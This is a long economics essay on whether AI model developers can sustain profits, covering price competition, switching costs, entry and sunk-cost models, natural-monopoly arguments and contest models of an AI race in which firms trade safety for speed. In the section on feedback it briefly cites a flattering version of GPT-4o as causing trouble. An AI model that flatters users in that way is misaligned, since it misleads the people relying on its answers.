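Even a long-lived model is worth little if its developer can't charge more than it costs to serve. Suppose two developers sell identical models that cost $2 per million tokens to run, and both charge $5. One cuts its price to $4.90 and takes every customer. The other responds with $4.80, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $2, below which they would lose money on each sale. In this process, called Bertrand competition, two firms are enough to push the price down to the serving cost, and neither can then recover any of its training cost.

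In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling tokens will bring little lasting profit in the long run, because leading models are much alike, customers can switch cheaply, developers can change prices at will, and the leading companies have similar finances.

Much of their case rests on the history of six industries that needed huge investment in infrastructure: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and aviation. In most of them, customers and the businesses built on top of the infrastructure got most of the benefit. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep only 2–4% of their revenue as profit.

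The exceptions were cloud computing, which made it costly for customers to leave, and leading-edge chip manufacturing, where the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly. Narayanan and Kapur think AI developers can be exceptions too, by selling applications and services that customers find hard to replace.

Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* takes the opposite view of the models themselves. Its analysts expect developers to build two moats, meaning advantages that rivals can't easily copy. First, more usage gives developers data to improve their models and tools, which then attract more usage. Second, larger developers get cheaper compute and accumulate training know-how. The analysts expect Chinese open-weight models to keep following the frontier without passing it, because they depend partly on learning from the outputs of American models.

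Morningstar accepts that these advantages are incomplete and names developments that would undermine its case: wide use of open-weight models by American companies, a shift to small free models that run on people's own devices, and public opposition to data centres. As evidence, it credits Anthropic with operating profits in the first two quarters of 2026, but the filing implies an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic could show a profit for that quarter only on an adjusted measure.

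### The evidence from prices

Prices have fallen as fast as they might in a commodity market. INET's *Neural Network Effects* reported that the cost of generating output with OpenAI's models fell 92% between March 2023 and October 2024. Morningstar estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability fell more than 90% in under two years.

That alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the cost of serving customers also fell. Anthropic's gross margin rose from 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% in the first half of 2026. If its price for a fixed task fell from $10 to $1 over that time, those margins would imply that its serving cost fell by 98%, from $8.80 to $0.15. Under Bertrand competition, nearly all of that saving would have gone to customers. Anthropic has also continued to cut prices. With Opus 5.5, it reduced the cost of a typical task by about 40% while, in its words, "preserving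 our margins".

Developers still charge a premium for their best models. Anthropic lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains why a customer might pay five times as much for Fable as for Sonnet. The relevant price is the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average.

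In PitchBook's example, an agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000 in each attempt, which costs $1.20 with Fable 5.1 and $0.24 with Sonnet 5.5. With invented success rates of 90% for Fable and 50% for Sonnet, a completed task costs $1.33 on average with Fable and $0.48 with Sonnet. PitchBook's own formula contradicts its claim that a model at a quarter of the price "that needs three tries is not cheaper", because three tries would cost three quarters as much.

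The argument is stronger when someone has to check the results. If each check costs $5 in employee time, a completed task costs $6.89 with Fable and $10.48 with Sonnet. The premium is therefore likely to last longest in work where mistakes are expensive to find. PitchBook adds that a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again, so repeated attempts help less than the formula implies.

Margins are high, but the compute shortage, which discourages price cuts, may explain them better than any moat does. Narayanan and Kapur cite American railways as a warning. The railways earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Once capacity caught up, competition squeezed margins and many companies went bankrupt. Anthropic also warns investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it.

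The shortage also means that the gross margin overstates the price-cost margin, because the gross margin reflects average serving costs, while Anthropic may have to rent compute for one more customer at the higher short-term price. If that price were double the average, the price-cost margin would be 70% instead of 85%. That is still far above the zero margin of Bertrand competition, but nobody has yet observed these margins in a market with spare chips.

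### The evidence from switching

A lasting advantage should make customers hard to lose, but Anthropic's sales terms fit the commodity view better. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, and many of its contracts allow customers to spend less or leave with little or no notice. It is offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. By the end of September, these and other contracts guaranteed $13.8 billion of future revenue, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace, while its compute contracts run for years.

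Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spend roughly nine times what they did a year earlier. This very high figure reflects how fast customers are adopting AI, but a customer could increase its spending ninefold and still move to OpenAI next month. Sacra notes that companies often use both developers and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best.

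Switching models takes some effort, though. INET's article pointed to the time people spend learning one system. Software that a customer has tuned to one model may also work badly with another, and security teams have to approve a new supplier. These obstacles are modest, and routing platforms such as OpenRouter reduce them further. The evidence best supports Morningstar on how high margins are today, and Narayanan and Kapur on how easily they could fall.

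### Moving into applications

Developers can make switching harder by building applications. Narayanan and Kapur note that business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because copies cost nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and the product stays useful for years. An AI application can also be hard to leave, because it can hold a company's documents, habits and permissions. It can stay useful for years, because the developer can replace the model underneath and users may not notice. But each answer uses compute, so serving customers still costs money.

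Anthropic already sells its own applications, such as Claude Code for programmers and Claude for Legal, alongside access to its models. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of its customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its model platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% in late 2025, according to Financial Express. OpenAI has built its coding tool, Codex, into ChatGPT.

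Application makers that buy access to AI models risk losing business to the models' developers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* describes a "wrapper trap", in which an application maker adds value by making up for what a model can't do. As the model improves, the application adds less value, and the developer can offer the same product itself.

A developer could keep its best models for its own products instead of selling access to them. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the right choice depends on the developer's lead. With a long lead, selling access at a high price is best. When several developers have equally good models, no model gives its developer an edge, and the profit comes from products. Withholding is tempting when the lead is narrow, because the developer can build products that competitors can't match until they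 have an equivalent model.

A developer that withholds its best model loses revenue from selling access to it. Suppose a developer earns $8 billion a year in gross profit from selling access and $2 billion from its own applications. If withholding the model halved the profit from access, profit from applications would have to triple to make up the loss. Few companies would risk that just before selling shares, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands". Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos models is already a milder form of withholding. The company gives safety as the reason, but the commercial effect on those left out could be similar.

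### Worse access for rivals

There is also a quieter option, which is to sell rivals the same model but serve them more slowly, allow them shorter inputs or give them new features later. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this pays. In the model, one supplier sells access to application makers and also competes against them with an application of its own. Giving rivals worse service sends some of their users to the supplier's application. It also drives some rivals away, and the supplier loses their access fees. Discrimination pays when

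α · m · s₀ · [(1 − s₀) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the gain from taking users:

- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model.
- m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application.
- s₀ is that application's market share, and s is the share of each rival.

The right side is the loss of access fees:

- p is the price of access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival buys it.
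- η measures how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service.
- q is the quality that rivals receive.

With invented values of α = 0.5, m = 2, s₀ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the left side is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With p = 0.4, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the right side is 0.20, so giving rivals worse service is profitable. If rivals are twice as ready to leave, η is 1 and the right side rises to 0.40, so the supplier does better by treating them well.

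Discrimination therefore becomes more attractive as the supplier's own applications become more profitable, and less attractive as access fees rise. If commoditisation pushes the price of access towards cost, the supplier has less to lose by discriminating against customers who buy it, and a greater need for its own applications to succeed.

The biggest simplification in Besanson's model is that it assumes a single supplier, when an application maker can choose among at least three leading developers. The paper accounts for that choice through η, which decides the example above and which nobody has measured. Besanson's ranking of companies, which puts Google and OpenAI in the conditions that most favour discrimination, rests on judgments about such values. For Anthropic, the risk of discrimination is concentrated in coding, where Claude Code competes with products built on Anthropic's models.

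Denying rivals the best model may work for longer than giving them slow service. Competition among ordinary models does not close the gap, so rivals can overcome the disadvantage only when another developer sells an equally good model.

Some application makers are already moving away from their model suppliers. According to Sacra, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Two cases aren't enough to estimate η. But Spellbook did so because Anthropic had become a competitor, and there was no report of worse service, so a developer that moves into applications can lose access revenue even if it treats every customer equally.

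## Working out how many firms the costs can support

A developer has to fund its research from its margin, which shrinks as rivals join the market. Past a certain number of firms, the margin no longer covers the cost of staying at the frontier. Economists find that number with an entry model, in which firms first decide whether to pay a fixed cost and then compete for customers. The cost is sunk by the time they compete, as with the steel plant in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the subject.

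### When the fixed cost is given

Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, derive the simplest version for telecoms companies. That version also fits the invented market, where S is $400 billion and F is $20 billion.

Suppose N equal firms sell the same thing and customers' total spending, S, is fixed. If one firm raises its output by 1%, total output rises by 1/N of a percent, so the price falls by about 1/N of a percent. The firm's revenue therefore rises by only (1 − 1/N)%, while its serving costs rise by 1%. It stops expanding when the extra revenue equals the extra cost, which happens when serving costs are 1 − 1/N of revenue. The remaining 1/N is the price-cost margin. Each firm takes in S/N, so it earns S/N × 1/N = S/N² before its fixed cost.

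Firms enter as long as S/N² is at least F. Setting the two equal gives N = √(S/F) = √20, or about 4.5, so four firms enter.

| Firms | Price ÷ marginal cost | Price-cost margin | Each firm's profit before fixed cost | After fixed cost | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% | $100 billion | $80 billion | 40% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 33% | $44.4 billion | $24.4 billion | 18% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 25% | $25 billion | $5 billion | 5% |
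| 5 | 1.25 | 20% | $16 billion | −$4 billion | −5% |
| 6 | 1.20 | 17% | $11.1 billion | −$8.9 billion | −13% |

A fifth firm would earn $16 billion against a cost of $20 billion, and its entry would leave the other four with the same loss. The 5% operating margin with four firms exists only because the number of firms must be a whole number.

A new firm takes customers from the others and pushes the price down, so the market must be four times as big to support twice as many firms. If revenue doubled every year while the fixed cost tripled, the invented market would go from four firms to three after the first year and to two after the second.

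Tougher price competition leaves room for fewer firms. Duvall and Ford use a number φ for how gently firms compete, so the margin is φ/N and the number of firms is √(φS/F). Quantity competition is the case φ = 1. At φ = 0.5, the invented market supports three firms, each with a price-cost margin of 17%. At φ = 0, which is Bertrand competition, only one firm enters, because a second would leave both unable to recover the fixed cost. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) reaches the same result for AI providers that pay a development cost, see who else has paid it and then set their prices. A market may therefore have only one firm because price competition would be fierce if a second entered.

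The right φ for AI depends on whether chips are scarce. Duvall and Ford cite Kreps and Scheinkman's 1983 result that firms that commit to capacity before setting prices reach the same outcome as firms that compete on quantity. AI developers make such commitments when they sign compute contracts years ahead. The result fails when firms have spare capacity, so a glut of chips would reduce margins first and the number of firms later.

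The formula doesn't work for a monopoly. If customers spend the same amount at any price, a sole seller would raise the price without limit, so Duvall and Ford have to add a price at which customers stop buying.

### When firms choose the fixed cost

A developer's research budget is an endogenous sunk cost because the developer chooses how much to spend, whereas the cost of a given type of factory is fixed. Sutton (1991), in *Sunk costs and market structure*, models such costs by adding a stage between entry and competition in which each firm chooses its quality.

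Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar, so a firm with a product that is 10% better can charge 10% more. Let one firm have quality u and each of its N − 1 rivals quality v. Its market share is then

1 − (N − 1) / (1 + (N − 1) × u/v)

which comes to 1/N when u and v are equal. The firm's margin still equals its market share, so it earns S × share² before its fixed cost. If three firms split the invented market and one of them improves its quality by 1%, its share rises from 33.3% to 33.8% and its earnings from $44.4 billion to $45.6 billion.

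For any number of firms, a 1% improvement adds 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ to earnings. The cost of quality rises with the power γ, so the same improvement costs an extra 1% of γF. Each firm keeps improving until the two are equal:

γF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Free entry again makes F equal to S/N². Substituting that cancels S from both sides and leaves

(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

Market size has dropped out. The number of firms depends only on how steeply the cost of quality rises.

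If γ is 4, doubling quality costs 16 times as much, and the formula gives 3.7, so three firms enter the invented market. Each spends $29.6 billion and earns $44.4 billion before that cost, which leaves $14.8 billion, an operating margin of about 11%. With a fourth firm, each would earn $25 billion and spend $28.1 billion.

If S doubles to $800 billion, six firms enter in the simple model, with an operating margin under 2%. In Sutton's model there are still three, each spending $59.3 billion, and customers' extra money pays for better products from the same companies.

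| γ | Cost of doubling quality | Firms that enter | Each firm's spending when S is $400 billion | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2 | $50 billion | 25% |
| 3 | 8 times | 3 | $39.5 billion | 4% |
| 4 | 16 times | 3 | $29.6 billion | 11% |
| 6 | 64 times | 4 | $18.8 billion | 6% |
| 8 | 256 times | 5 | $12.8 billion | 4% |

The operating margins vary unevenly because the number of firms is rounded to a whole number. When quality is expensive to improve, firms stop competing on it sooner, which leaves room for more firms.

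Real firms also pay a basic set-up cost before they spend anything on quality. While the market is small, they offer the minimum quality and the simple model applies. Once the market passes a certain size, they start to outspend each other on quality. In a numerical example from *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011), the market has just over three firms at that point, and the number falls towards 2.6 as the market keeps growing. Customers still gain, because quality rises faster than price. Etro (2014) also found that the number of firms rises and then falls as a market grows, in a model where research cuts production costs.

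Duvall and Ford show that the number of firms keeps growing slowly if the set-up cost is large compared with the cost of quality. Sutton's own review of the evidence, in *Market Structure* (2007), covers fifteen years of work on the bounds approach, so called because the theory gives a minimum level of concentration that a real industry can exceed.

Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, suggested that Sutton's theory could explain the genetically modified crop industry, where six firms ran over 80% of American crop trials. US biotechnology companies were then spending 71% of their sales on research, against 10.5% in pharmaceuticals. Anthropic spent 60% in the first half of 2026, which is closer to the biotechnology figure.

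### What the frontier costs

Estimates of training costs vary enormously, partly because they include different costs. The table includes figures from *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review.

| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4, 2023 | over $100 million | Goldstein and Salib |
| Training Gemini Ultra, 2023, compute only | $130 million | Korinek and Vipra |
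| Training DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | $5.4 million | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Training GPT-4.5, 2025 | $340 million | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| One frontier-class training run, 2026 | about $1.5 billion | Matsuoka |
| OpenAI's research and development, four months of 2025 | about $5 billion | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Anthropic's research and development, first half of 2026 | $9.7 billion | Kahn |

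The last two rows also cover staff, failed experiments and work on later models. AgentWiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of a $5 billion research budget at OpenAI went on final training runs. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for the other 90% too, so the cost of a final training run is too low a value for F.

Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years, while spending on it had grown 3.1-fold a year because chips became cheaper. They say simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. That result depends heavily on the starting figure. An earlier draft, Korinek and Vipra (2024), put Gemini's training cost at $630 million, nearly five times the later figure of $130 million. Seven years of 3.1-fold annual growth would turn $630 million into $1.7 trillion,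 but $130 million into about $360 billion. Matsuoka's projection of $18–38 billion for 2030 is far lower and implies that costs will roughly double each year.

The ratio of fixed cost to revenue is easier to use than these levels. In the simple model with N firms, a firm that just breaks even spends 1/N of its revenue on its fixed cost. Anthropic's ratio of 60% would mean the market could support fewer than two such firms. But this year's research generates next year's sales, and Anthropic's revenue is growing very fast. If revenue tripled before the research paid off, the ratio would be 20% and the market could support five. The number of firms depends more on how long the growth lasts than on what a model costs to train.

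The simple model underestimates today's margins. It gives a price-cost margin of 33% with three equal firms, and 55% for a firm with 55% of the market, which is Anthropic's share of companies' API spending. Anthropic's actual margin was probably at least 70%, and the shortage of chips would explain the difference.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. RAND's Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk designed a test for AI in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). They adapt general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way companies produce foundation models, then apply them to the current market. The test covers pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, but not the applications that companies build on them.

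The invented market meets the cost criterion at any size, because one firm would pay the $20 billion once while four pay it four times, and serving customers costs the same either way. Yet four firms survive there. The criterion measures whether duplication wastes money, not how many firms can stay in business. The extra $60 billion isn't all wasted, because competition among the four brings the price down to 1.33 times marginal cost.

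Goldstein and Salib point out that high fixed costs and low marginal costs aren't enough for a natural monopoly. Once a ping-pong ball factory is at full capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could. The comparison doesn't fit AI well, because a developer with full data centres can rent more chips and run the model it already has, while a newcomer needs both the chips and a model.

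They also argue that training costs are small compared with sales. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. But OpenAI's research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out cost more than a third of that revenue.

Korinek and Vipra are more worried about concentration. They say rising costs are quickly reducing the number of developers a market of a given size can support, and that nobody can tell whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Their case rests partly on economies of scale and scope. To illustrate scope, the invented market can be divided into eight uses of $50 billion each, such as law and programming. A specialist that joined the four general developers in one of these uses would earn 50/25 = $2 billion. It couldn't pay $20 billion for its own frontier model, but it might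 cover its costs by adapting an open-weight model for less than $2 billion.

Newcomers face other disadvantages too. The best researchers want to work where there is plenty of compute, so a new company has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. Google, Meta and xAI can also train on data from their own platforms. Korinek and Vipra think these pressures help explain some unusual deals in 2024, such as Microsoft hiring most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paying it $650 million for a licence. In Sheldon's account of the entry model, an industry with too many firms for all of them to recover their costs shrinks in much the same way, through mergers or because some firms don't replace their old plant.

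The sharpest disagreement is over feedback, where a lead produces a bigger lead. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* measures the strength of this feedback as the ratio of how much a developer's data improves its models to how quickly that data goes stale. Above a critical ratio, the industry tends towards natural monopoly, and the paper argues that training on human feedback and on synthetic data is pushing AI past that point.

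Goldstein and Salib reply that most progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. The scarce inputs are good problems and virtual environments, which engineers build. They consider user data almost irrelevant and cite OpenAI's trouble with a flattering version of GPT-4o as evidence that too much of it can do harm. This is a good argument against expecting a monopoly built on user numbers. But if progress depends on what engineers build, the advantage goes to the firm that spends most on research, as in Sutton's model.

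Korinek and Vipra describe another kind of feedback, in which a developer with better internal models may use them to develop the next ones faster. This would not require user data.

### What lets followers in

Goldstein and Salib say that earlier warnings about AI monopoly, including Korinek and Vipra's, came before both reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap open-weight models. But at least one study they list, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* by Xu, Wang and colleagues, came out later, in October 2025. Goldstein and Salib's main point still stands, because much of the earlier literature assumed that only companies able to pay for the most expensive training runs could compete.

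Their central idea is fast following. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway boom in which the price of laying track halved just as quickly, so that a company could wait a few years and build a rival line cheaply. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4 for about a twentieth of the training cost. (They write that this took "just a year", but the gap between the releases was nearly two.)

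The effect of cheaper methods on the number of firms depends on the model. In the simple one, halving F raises the number of firms in the invented market from four to six. In Sutton's model, if quality becomes half as expensive for everyone, each of the three firms still spends $29.6 billion and its products get 19% better. In that model, cheaper methods make room for more firms only if they help followers more than leaders.

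A follower can avoid some of the work of developing a model by training on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, or by starting from published weights. Suppose a follower in Sutton's version of the invented market offers 90% of the three leaders' quality at the same serving cost. It gets 19% of the market and earns $14.3 billion. Reaching that quality independently would cost $19.4 billion, so it would stay out. If copying cuts that cost by more than about a quarter, it enters, and each leader's earnings fall to $29.2 billion, just under the $29.6 billion it has already spent, which wipes out its operating margin.

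A follower with less than two-thirds of the leaders' quality would sell nothing in this example. In practice open-weight models can survive with lower quality, because many of them cost less to run.

Leaders can respond by publishing less. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a developer that releases its first model more openly is more likely to lose its customer to a rival later. It can keep the rival out by restricting openness from the start or by committing to a low price, but only restricting openness lets it charge a monopoly price afterwards. Leaders therefore partly control F, at least for anyone who hopes to build on their work.

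Goldstein and Salib also argue that because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, a company can get close to the frontier for a small fraction of the cost. In Sutton's terms, γ is high. If doubling quality cost 100 times as much, γ would be about 6.6 and five firms would enter. If it cost 1,000 times as much, six would enter.

But γ concerns quality as customers value it, which may differ from performance on tests. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a study of AI's energy use, separates the two. In its model, a capability x requires compute of x^(1+α), while customers' willingness to pay rises with capability with its own exponent. Dividing the first exponent by the second gives a rough value for γ. If compute rises with the eighth power of capability and willingness to pay with its square, γ is 4 and there is room for three firms rather than five.

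Goldstein and Salib also give a scenario for about 2045 in which four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1% as profit, because competition holds prices close to the cost of energy and compute. If that 1% is what remains after serving customers, the entry model implies that all four can stay at the frontier only if doing so costs each of them at most $100 billion a year. That is 1% of revenue, compared with Anthropic's 60%. If staying there cost more, some of the four would leave, and the survivors' margins would rise.

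Investors can keep a market crowded for a while. In the simple version of the invented market, a fifth firm can stay if a backer is willing to lose $4 billion a year. All five firms then lose that much, so the original four also need backers willing to take losses. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 from investors that included Amazon and Nvidia. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sets out possible futures according to whether governments or private companies pay for training. Many backers accept losses because they hope to own the eventual winner, so firms enter to compete for that prize rather than to earn a yearly profit.

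### Telling the two models apart

The two models differ most over what happens when the market grows or methods improve, and AI has recently had plenty of both.

After DeepSeek showed how to train a strong model cheaply, the leaders' budgets went up. GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, and Matsuoka's estimate for a frontier run in 2026 is more than four times what GPT-4.5 cost. This fits Sutton's model, in which firms spend their savings on quality, but it doesn't rule out the simple model, because the market was also growing and investors were eager to pay.

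Research spending as a share of revenue is a cleaner measure. When the invented market doubles in size, the share falls from 20% to 15% in the simple model and stays at 22% in Sutton's model. Anthropic's total running costs fell from 2.75 times its revenue in 2025 to 1.04 times in the first half of 2026, but a company whose sales grow that fast may not have had time to spend the money. Several years of accounts from several developers would settle which model fits better.

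If the simple model is right, concentration should keep falling as the market grows, provided revenue outpaces fixed costs. In Sutton's model, it stops falling at a floor. The concentration index in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* fell by 1,343 points in the year to early 2024, by 925 in the next year and by 204 in the year to early 2026. That looks like a floor, at a level equivalent to nearly five equal-sized firms, and concentration has even risen in Menlo's figures for companies' spending. Both series are short, and the index relies on estimated market shares.

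The link between training costs and prices also gives an estimate of γ itself, because prices in Sutton's model are proportional to quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that prices rise 0.43% for each 1% increase in training cost, which implies that γ is about 2.3 and that the market has room for only two firms. But the margin of error on the 0.43% runs from about zero to 0.86%, which would allow anything from two firms to dozens. A better estimate would need each developer's whole research budget, year by year, and the prices customers pay for successive models. Anthropic has begun to publish such accounts. OpenAI's figures reach the public mainly through leaked documents, and Google doesn't report its model business separately.

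## Modelling an unregulated race

Developers in a race compete for current customers and for a prize, the extra value that goes to whichever company wins commercial leadership. The hope of winning this prize can lead a company to spend far more than its sales would justify. Economists model this competition as a contest, as they also do with lobbying, elections and patents.

### What firms spend to win

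In the simplest contest, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends $100 billion while its rivals spend $300 billion between them has a 25% chance. Losers don't get their money back.

Suppose N equal firms compete for a prize V. An extra dollar raises a firm's chance of winning by its rivals' spending divided by the square of total spending. The firm stops adding money when that gain, multiplied by V, is worth exactly a dollar. With equal firms, this happens when each one spends

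V(N − 1)/N²

In the invented market, three firms compete for an invented prize of $900 billion, which the winner collects once, on top of its sales. Each firm spends $200 billion, so together they spend $600 billion, two thirds of the prize. With an equal chance of winning, each expects a net gain from the prize of $300 billion − $200 billion = $100 billion.

| Firms | Each spends ($ billion) | All spend ($ billion) | Share of the prize used up | Each expects to keep ($ billion) |
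|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 450 | 50% | 225 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 67% | 100 |
| 4 | 169 | 675 | 75% | 56 |
| 9 | 89 | 800 | 89% | 11 |

When a fourth firm joins, each firm spends a little less, but total spending rises and each firm's expected gain almost halves. No firm actually receives this average gain. With three firms, the winner gains $700 billion and the other two lose $200 billion each.

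Each firm expects to keep V/N², which has the same form as its profit before fixed costs in the entry model. *Markets for Influence* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2009) traces this match to proofs from the 1990s that a Tullock contest is the same game as quantity competition between firms whose customers spend a fixed total. Customers in the invented market also spend a fixed total, so the two calculations are consistent.

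Menezes and Quiggin add that the waste depends on what firms commit to. If compute decides the race, three developers that each fix a budget spend the equivalent of two thirds of the prize. If each fixes the quantity of compute it will buy, they spend half. If they bid against each other on price, the whole prize goes to the suppliers. One firm's race spending is always another firm's revenue, which helps explain why chip makers have done so well from the race without competing in it.

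Spending can also be more or less decisive. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) sets out a general form of the contest in which each firm's spending is raised to an exponent. With a high exponent, a small lead in spending brings a large lead in the odds of winning, and in the extreme the biggest spender always wins. With three firms and an exponent of 1.5, each firm spends $300 billion, so together they spend as much as the $900 billion they are competing for. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI, but DeepSeek's success on a small budget suggests that it is low.

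According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), five to ten firms that move one after another, rather than all at once, together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. AI developers announce many of their compute deals publicly, so later movers can see what their rivals have committed to.

### Patent races

Patent-race models start from research and reach nearly the same result. In the models of Loury (1979) and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), each firm makes the discovery at a random time, which tends to come sooner the more the firm spends on research. The first firm to succeed takes the prize. If each of three firms makes the discovery at an average rate of once in six years, together they average once in two years, and each has a one-in-three chance of being first. If one firm doubles its rate, its chance of being first rises to one in two, and the expected wait falls from two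 years to 18 months.

The Tullock contest captures the change in the odds of winning but not the shorter wait for the prize. *Optimal Sequential Contests* credits Baye and Hoppe (2003) with proving that the two models are equivalent, but the equivalence holds for patient firms, which don't care when the prize arrives. A developer paying for data centres by the month does care, so it has another reason to hurry.

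Harris and Vickers (1987) let two firms adjust their spending as the race unfolds. As *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* describes the model, progress is uncertain and the loser gets a smaller reward instead of nothing. That reward affects spending because firms compete for the difference between winning and losing. If each loser in the invented contest still collected $300 billion, three firms would compete for a difference of $600 billion and spend $133 billion each instead of $200 billion.

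### Winning by skimping on safety

None of these models includes the possibility of an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added it, and later work on AI races often returns to its model. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability that nothing goes badly wrong.

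If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", though it needn't involve ill will. It measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cost is the extra risk ε, which counts only if the team wins, one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

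s = μ/(en)

With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. With three teams, halving e lowers it from 67% to 33%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when all three teams know one another's capabilities. The leader can then see how close the runner-up is and takes as much risk as it needs to stay in front, which raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%.

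Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams need to cut corners on safety, and a crowded field makes it unlikely that a weak team will win. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extended the model with a pledge that the winner will give away part of its profits. Sharing narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering e. If a pledge halved e from 1 to 0.5, the risk for three teams that know one another's capabilities would fall from 75% to 53%.

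### Dividing scarce resources between speed and safety

Armstrong and colleagues' model treats capability as a matter of luck, but in practice it takes money and chips, which a developer could also spend on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model that choice for firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Moving faster raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while working on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down.

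They find that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk of doom rises. A fixed pool is a reasonable model of an industry short of chips, where a new developer has to use chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Gan (2026) also finds, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, that each developer races harder when there are more developers.

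An invented race, much simpler than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, reproduces the main effects:

- Equal firms share a fixed pool, and each splits its part between speed and safety.
- A firm's odds of arriving first rise with the square of its speed spending.
- A firm that puts 30% of its resources into speed has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it arrives first, and likewise for other percentages.
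- Arriving first without a disaster is worth $900 billion (V). A disaster costs every firm $1.8 trillion (D), including firms that never raced.

Suppose a firm increases its speed spending by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by 2(N − 1)/N percent, and a win instead of a loss brings it the prize whenever there is no disaster. The $1.8 trillion doesn't enter this part of the calculation, because the firm suffers a disaster whoever causes it. The cost is a 1% higher risk of causing the disaster itself, which matters only if it wins. The firm stops shifting resources when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

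p/(1 − p) = 2 × (N − 1)/N × V/(V + D)

where p is the probability of disaster. The middle term is what the number of firms changes. It's a half with two firms and close to one with many, because a firm with a small chance of winning has more of its rivals' chances to take. With the numbers above, the last term is one third.

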